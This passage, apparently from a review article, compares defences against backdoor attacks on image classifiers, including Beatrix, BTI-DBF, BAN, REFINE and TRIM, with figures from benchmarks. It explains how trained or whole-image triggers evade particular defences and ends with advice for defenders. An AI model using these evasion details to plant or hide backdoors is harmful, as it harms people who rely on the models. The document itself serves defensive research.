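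An attacker who trains the model can train it to evade Beatrix. The paper tested this by adding a loss that makes the Gram matrices of triggered images resemble those of the target class. On CIFAR-10, a moderate weight on this loss left attack success at 94.6% and clean accuracy at 89.8%, about four points below the ordinary attack. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, Beatrix detected only 51.7% of the triggered images. Doubling the weight reduced the detection rate to 14.0% but also cut clean accuracy to 69.5%. An attacker who only supplies images cannot add this loss.

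### BTI-DBF and BAN: separating features and disturbing weights

BTI-DBF, a trigger inversion defence from 2024, first identifies the features a model needs for its normal task and then looks for the trigger in the others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, write its first step as a search for a mask m that minimises

L(c(g(x)·m), y) − L(c(g(x)·(1 − m)), y).

Here g(x) is the list of features just before the model's final layer c, and y is the correct label. The first loss is low if the selected features are enough to classify the image, and the second is high if the remaining features give a wrong answer. BTI-DBF then trains a generator to alter clean images so that the selected features stay the same and the others change as much as possible. The generator can alter each image differently, and the defender does not have to search each class separately.

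Xu and colleagues found a flaw in the first step. Nothing limits how many features the mask can select, so the search can meet its objective by selecting all of them, without separating anything. The first loss is then as low as in normal use. The second is high because the final layer receives only zeros, so its predictions are little better than chance, which gives a loss of about 2.3 with ten classes.

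The corrected version of BTI-DBF adds a penalty on the size of the mask. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the original flagged none of 20 models backdoored with Blended, which puts one faint pattern on every image, while the corrected version flagged all 20. For BadNets, the number of models flagged rose from 5 to 18.

BAN adds noise to the model's weights by replacing each weight w with (1 + δ)w, choosing small values of δ that raise the error on clean images as much as possible. In a backdoored model, this tends to activate the shortcut to the target label. Suppose the noise makes a ten-class model mislabel 450 of 1,000 clean images. Without a backdoor, each wrong class might receive about 50 of them, while in a backdoored model 350 might go to the target label, "aeroplane". BAN strengthens this concentration by using the corrected mask to keep only the features that matter least for the normal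 task.

Across three network designs, BAN flagged 59 of 60 models with the input-aware backdoor and none of 60 clean models. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the 60 backdoored models.

To remove a backdoor, Xu and colleagues' method, BAN, fine-tunes the model to classify clean images correctly both with and without the noise. On CIFAR-10, this cut the success of the input-aware attack from 97.9% to 1.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to 92.8%. Fine-tuning without the noise did slightly better, with 0.5% attack success and 94.1% clean accuracy. The noise did help against BadNets, where BAN reduced attack success to 2.0%, compared with 87.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

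Removal costs more accuracy on harder datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, BAN's fine-tuning stopped the input-aware attack but lowered clean accuracy from 58.5% to 50.0%.

Xu and colleagues also tested BAN against two attacks that give triggered and clean images similar features in the model, and report that BAN still detected both. Neither attack was designed to resist noise on the weights, so the tests do not show how BAN would perform against an attacker who trained the model to resist such noise.

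### REFINE: changing what the labels mean

*REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) leaves the suspect model unchanged and alters every image before it reaches the model. A simple alteration strong enough to destroy the trigger also destroys information the model needs to classify the image. REFINE tries to avoid this by shuffling which class each of the model's labels stands for.

Suppose there are three classes, and the defender decides that the model's "ship" will now mean "cat", its "cat" will mean "dog", and its "dog" will mean "ship". A U-Net learns to redraw pictures of cats until the model labels them "ship". Because the U-Net no longer has to preserve the features of a cat, it can change the picture much more, which is likely to break the trigger. Training uses the model's own predictions on clean images instead of human labels. A contrastive loss keeps redrawn pictures of the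 same class close together.

Chen and colleagues support the design with a theorem that bounds how much a model's output can change, on average, when an alteration changes its internal representation only slightly. This explains why small alterations often fail to remove a backdoor, but it does not prove that larger ones succeed.

In tests with seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and a 50-class ImageNet subset, REFINE reduced attack success to below 3% every time. Clean accuracy fell by less than three percentage points on CIFAR-10. When REFINE ran without shuffled labels, BadNets still succeeded 70.8% of the time.

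These success rates may overstate how well REFINE restores the correct labels. If the attacker's target is "dog" and the trigger survives the redrawing, the model outputs "dog" and REFINE translates this to "ship". The attack then counts as a failure, even though the image is still mislabelled. The main tables do not give the share of triggered images that REFINE labels correctly, which would show how often this happens.

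None of the seven attacks in REFINE's evaluation uses a trained trigger generator, and the closest is WaNet's fixed warp. REFINE's results are therefore only indirect evidence about Nguyen and Tran's triggers or the hidden-string attack.

### Repairing the image

Other defences try to restore the original image. ShrinkPad shrinks an image and pads its edges. ZIP blurs the image and then uses a diffusion model to restore the lost detail. SampDetox, which weakened the density-aware attack, also removes triggers from images.

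Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, designed a method called TRIM for defenders who can only send images to a model and read its predictions. It works in four steps:

1. A segmentation model divides the image into regions, and TRIM ignores those that cover more than a quarter of it, since they probably contain the main object or the background.
2. An image-editing method paints over one region at a time, using its surroundings as a guide.
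3. TRIM sends each edited image to the classifier and marks the region as suspicious if the prediction changes.
4. It paints over all the suspicious regions in the original image and uses the new prediction.

The input-aware attack was the hardest of those they tested. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 98.1% |
| ShrinkPad | 69.9% | 47.3% |
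| ZIP | 77.6% | 31.4% |
| FLARE | 83.5% | 21.6% |
| TRIM | 86.0% | 16.3% |

TRIM did best, but one triggered image in six still received the target label. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy explain that triggers made for single images are harder to isolate region by region and rarely match the suspicious regions that TRIM has stored from earlier images. TRIM worked better on VSSC, Wang and colleagues' attack, which draws an object such as a red flower into each picture. On a ten-class ImageNet subset, TRIM reduced attack success from 91.6% to 5.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 78.7%. The flower differs from picture to picture, but it occupies a compact region that a segmentation model can find.

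The main comparison uses triggers of 3 × 3 pixels, according to its caption, although the title suggests the paper covers more than small patches. If the Blended attack was also limited to that size, the drop in its success rate from 100% to 6.1% on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that the defence works against patterns covering the whole image. The average for the ImageNet subset includes an attack that succeeded only 10.5% of the time without a defence, which is about chance with ten classes. Without that attack, the average falls from 95.5% to 4.8%, a larger drop than the published 78.5% to 5.1%.

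### Does variation defeat defences?

The creators of the early attacks argued that defences failed because the trigger changed from image to image. Xu and colleagues' results allow a partial test, because they applied several defences to the same five attacks. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 20 models per attack in the detection tests:

| Attack | Trigger | Flagged by Neural Cleanse | Flagged by original BTI-DBF | Attack success after ordinary fine-tuning |
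|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Same small patch | 20 | 5 | 87.8% |
| Blended | Same faint pattern over the whole image | 20 | 0 | 99.99% |
| WaNet | Same warp of the whole image | 11 | 7 | 1.1% |
| BppAttack | Fewer brightness levels | 0 | 20 | 4.5% |
| Input-aware | Pattern computed for each image | 0 | 19 | 0.5% |

The Neural Cleanse results support the original argument. Neural Cleanse flagged every model with the Blended pattern, which covers the whole image, but missed every input-aware model. Spreading a trigger across the image was therefore not enough to evade detection. Varying the trigger from image to image was not enough by itself either, since Neural Cleanse detected Nguyen and Tran's model when its triggers differed but still worked on other images.

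BTI-DBF had almost the opposite results, finding nearly all the input-aware models and none of the Blended ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to how strongly a trigger stands out in the model's features. They find that BadNets and Blended triggers stand out less than those of the other three attacks. But the corrected version flagged at least 18 of 20 models for every attack, so much of the difference came from the missing penalty.

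Control of training seems to explain the fine-tuning results better than variation in the triggers does. The three attacks that fine-tuning stopped all rely on control of training, while BadNets and Blended only need poisoned data. The hidden-string attack also uses triggers that vary with the input, but its attacker only supplies images, and it largely survived simple fine-tuning in tests of the density-aware attack. However, those tests used different settings from the other fine-tuning tests.

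Chen and colleagues' tests help to separate the effect of spread from that of variation, since they include several triggers that use the same pattern or transformation on every image. BDMAE is a defence that masks parts of a picture and restores them with an autoencoder. The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 after each defence:

| Trigger | After BDMAE | After BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, wrong labels (BadNets) | 3.2% | 5.6% |
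| Same patch, correct labels (Turner and co-authors) | 4.6% | 88.9% |
| Faint pattern over the whole image (Blended) | 84.8% | 61.5% |
| Warp of the whole image (WaNet) | 99.9% | 4.4% |

BDMAE removes the patches but fails on both whole-image triggers, as expected of a defence that looks for a trigger in part of the image. A trigger that covers the whole image can evade it even if the trigger is the same in every image.

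Chen and colleagues show that BTI-DBF can reconstruct the BadNets patch but not the Blended pattern. The pattern's spread across the image does not alone explain this difference, because BTI-DBF stopped the warp, which also covers the whole image. BTI-DBF also failed on the BadNets patch when the poisoned images kept their correct labels, so the way the attacker planted the trigger made more difference than its shape. On the ImageNet subset, BTI-DBF failed on the warp too, leaving attack success at 92.2%.

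Beatrix also detected a fixed transformation less reliably than an input-specific trigger. On CIFAR-10, it caught 89.9% of WaNet's images at a false-alarm rate of 5%, compared with 99.0% of the input-aware attack's images at about the same false-alarm rate.

*A4O* (Vu, Tran and colleagues, 2025) relies on faint triggers rather than triggers that vary between images. It weakens several types of trigger, such as a patch, a warp and a blended pattern, and puts them all on the same image. Some training images carry only one weakened trigger and keep their correct labels, which teaches the model to respond only to the combination. Vu and colleagues report that the attack has a high success rate and evades current defences, both with fixed triggers alone and with generated ones added.

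They justify the design by claiming that weaker triggers are less effective and harder to detect. Their introductory experiment measures only attack success and clean accuracy, so it supports only the claim about effectiveness. The attack also alters many images. In their settings, 10% of the training set carries the full combination, and the correctly labelled extras are in addition to that.

A trigger escapes a defence when it breaks an assumption the defence relies on. Triggers that can't be reused on other images defeat a search for one pattern that works on every image, and triggers that cover the whole image defeat a search for a suspicious region. Neither property reliably defeats a defence that examines activations or weights.

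### Can published results be compared?

Published figures are hard to compare even when two papers test the same defence on the same attack and dataset. On CIFAR-10 models with the Blended backdoor, Chen and colleagues found that ShrinkPad left clean accuracy at 84.0%, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found 41.7%. The models had almost the same accuracy before the defence, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used a larger network and enlarged the images before classifying them. Their own results for ShrinkPad range from 41.7% to 86.1% across five attacks, so a defence can look good or bad depending on the model it protects.

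The papers also measure different things. BAN reports detection results by model, while Beatrix reports its batch results by class and its single-image results by image. REFINE and TRIM report how often an attack still works. Detecting a backdoored model does not repair it, and a repair method can stop an attack without showing that one took place.

Another gap is that most defence papers test only dirty-label attacks, which give poisoned samples the wrong label, according to the 2025 review by Abad, Krček and colleagues. Xu and colleagues also test only these attacks. Success against them may not carry over to attacks with correct labels, since BTI-DBF failed on a correctly labelled patch.

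The defences also need different resources, and the papers measured computing times on different hardware:

| Defence | Clean images | Access to the model | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beatrix | 30 per class in the main tests, but 8 still identified the target | Internal activations | 0.00004 seconds per image after preparation |
| BTI-DBF | A small set | Weights | 77 seconds on CIFAR-10, 97 minutes on 200 ImageNet classes |
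| BAN | 1% of the training set's size to detect, 5% to remove | Weights | 56 seconds on CIFAR-10, 19 minutes on 200 ImageNet classes |
| REFINE | Thousands, without labels | Weights, or predictions with a surrogate model | 37 minutes to train on CIFAR-10 |
| TRIM | None | Predictions | 0.02 to 5.9 seconds per repainted region |

REFINE's need for data limits its practical use. When Chen and colleagues gave it only a fifth of CIFAR-10, attack success stayed at 2.2%, but clean accuracy fell to 83.9%, compared with 92.3% without the defence.

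TRIM's running time is less certain. Its high-quality method takes 5.9 seconds per region, and an image in the ImageNet subset has about 50 regions, so one image could take around five minutes. However, another table in the paper gives about seven seconds for the same number of regions. Both figures can be right only if TRIM repaints many regions at once or uses a faster method. Storing the features of earlier regions reduces the repainting, and after 1,000 images only 28% of regions still needed it.

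### What can a team that trains on outside images do?

A team that trains its own model has the dataset, the weights and control of training, so it can use any of these defences. It also needs trusted images from a source the attacker could not reach. For a ten-class dataset of 50,000 images, 2,500 trusted images would match the number BAN used for removal and far exceed the 300 that Beatrix needed.

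Before training, the team can compare class sizes and check the labels against a second source, such as a vision-language model. These checks take little effort and work well on dirty-label attacks such as the hidden-string attack, which greatly enlarged its target class.

BAN is a reasonable first test after training, because it takes minutes and gave no false alarms on 60 clean CIFAR-10 models. The team can then run Beatrix on the images of each class to look for a poisoned group. The two methods use different evidence, so an attack that evades one may not evade the other. Neural Cleanse is useful for fixed patterns, but passing it is almost no evidence that a model is free of input-specific triggers.

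If a test detects a possible backdoor, the team can discard the suspicious images and retrain, which someone who receives only the finished model cannot do. If the team cannot identify those images, fine-tuning with BAN's noise is safer than ordinary fine-tuning, which left BadNets and Blended largely intact. Neither method is guaranteed to work, because the density-aware attack survived several kinds of fine-tuning and BAN was not tested against it.

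Clean-label triggers made by a generator, such as those of COMBAT and BadHash, are still the largest gap, because the poisoned images have correct labels and the main tests of Beatrix, BAN, REFINE and TRIM include neither attack. Both attacks may alter much of the target class, so the team can make them harder by limiting how many images of any one class come from a single outside source. This limit would not stop every such attack, because COMBAT often succeeded with very few poisoned images.
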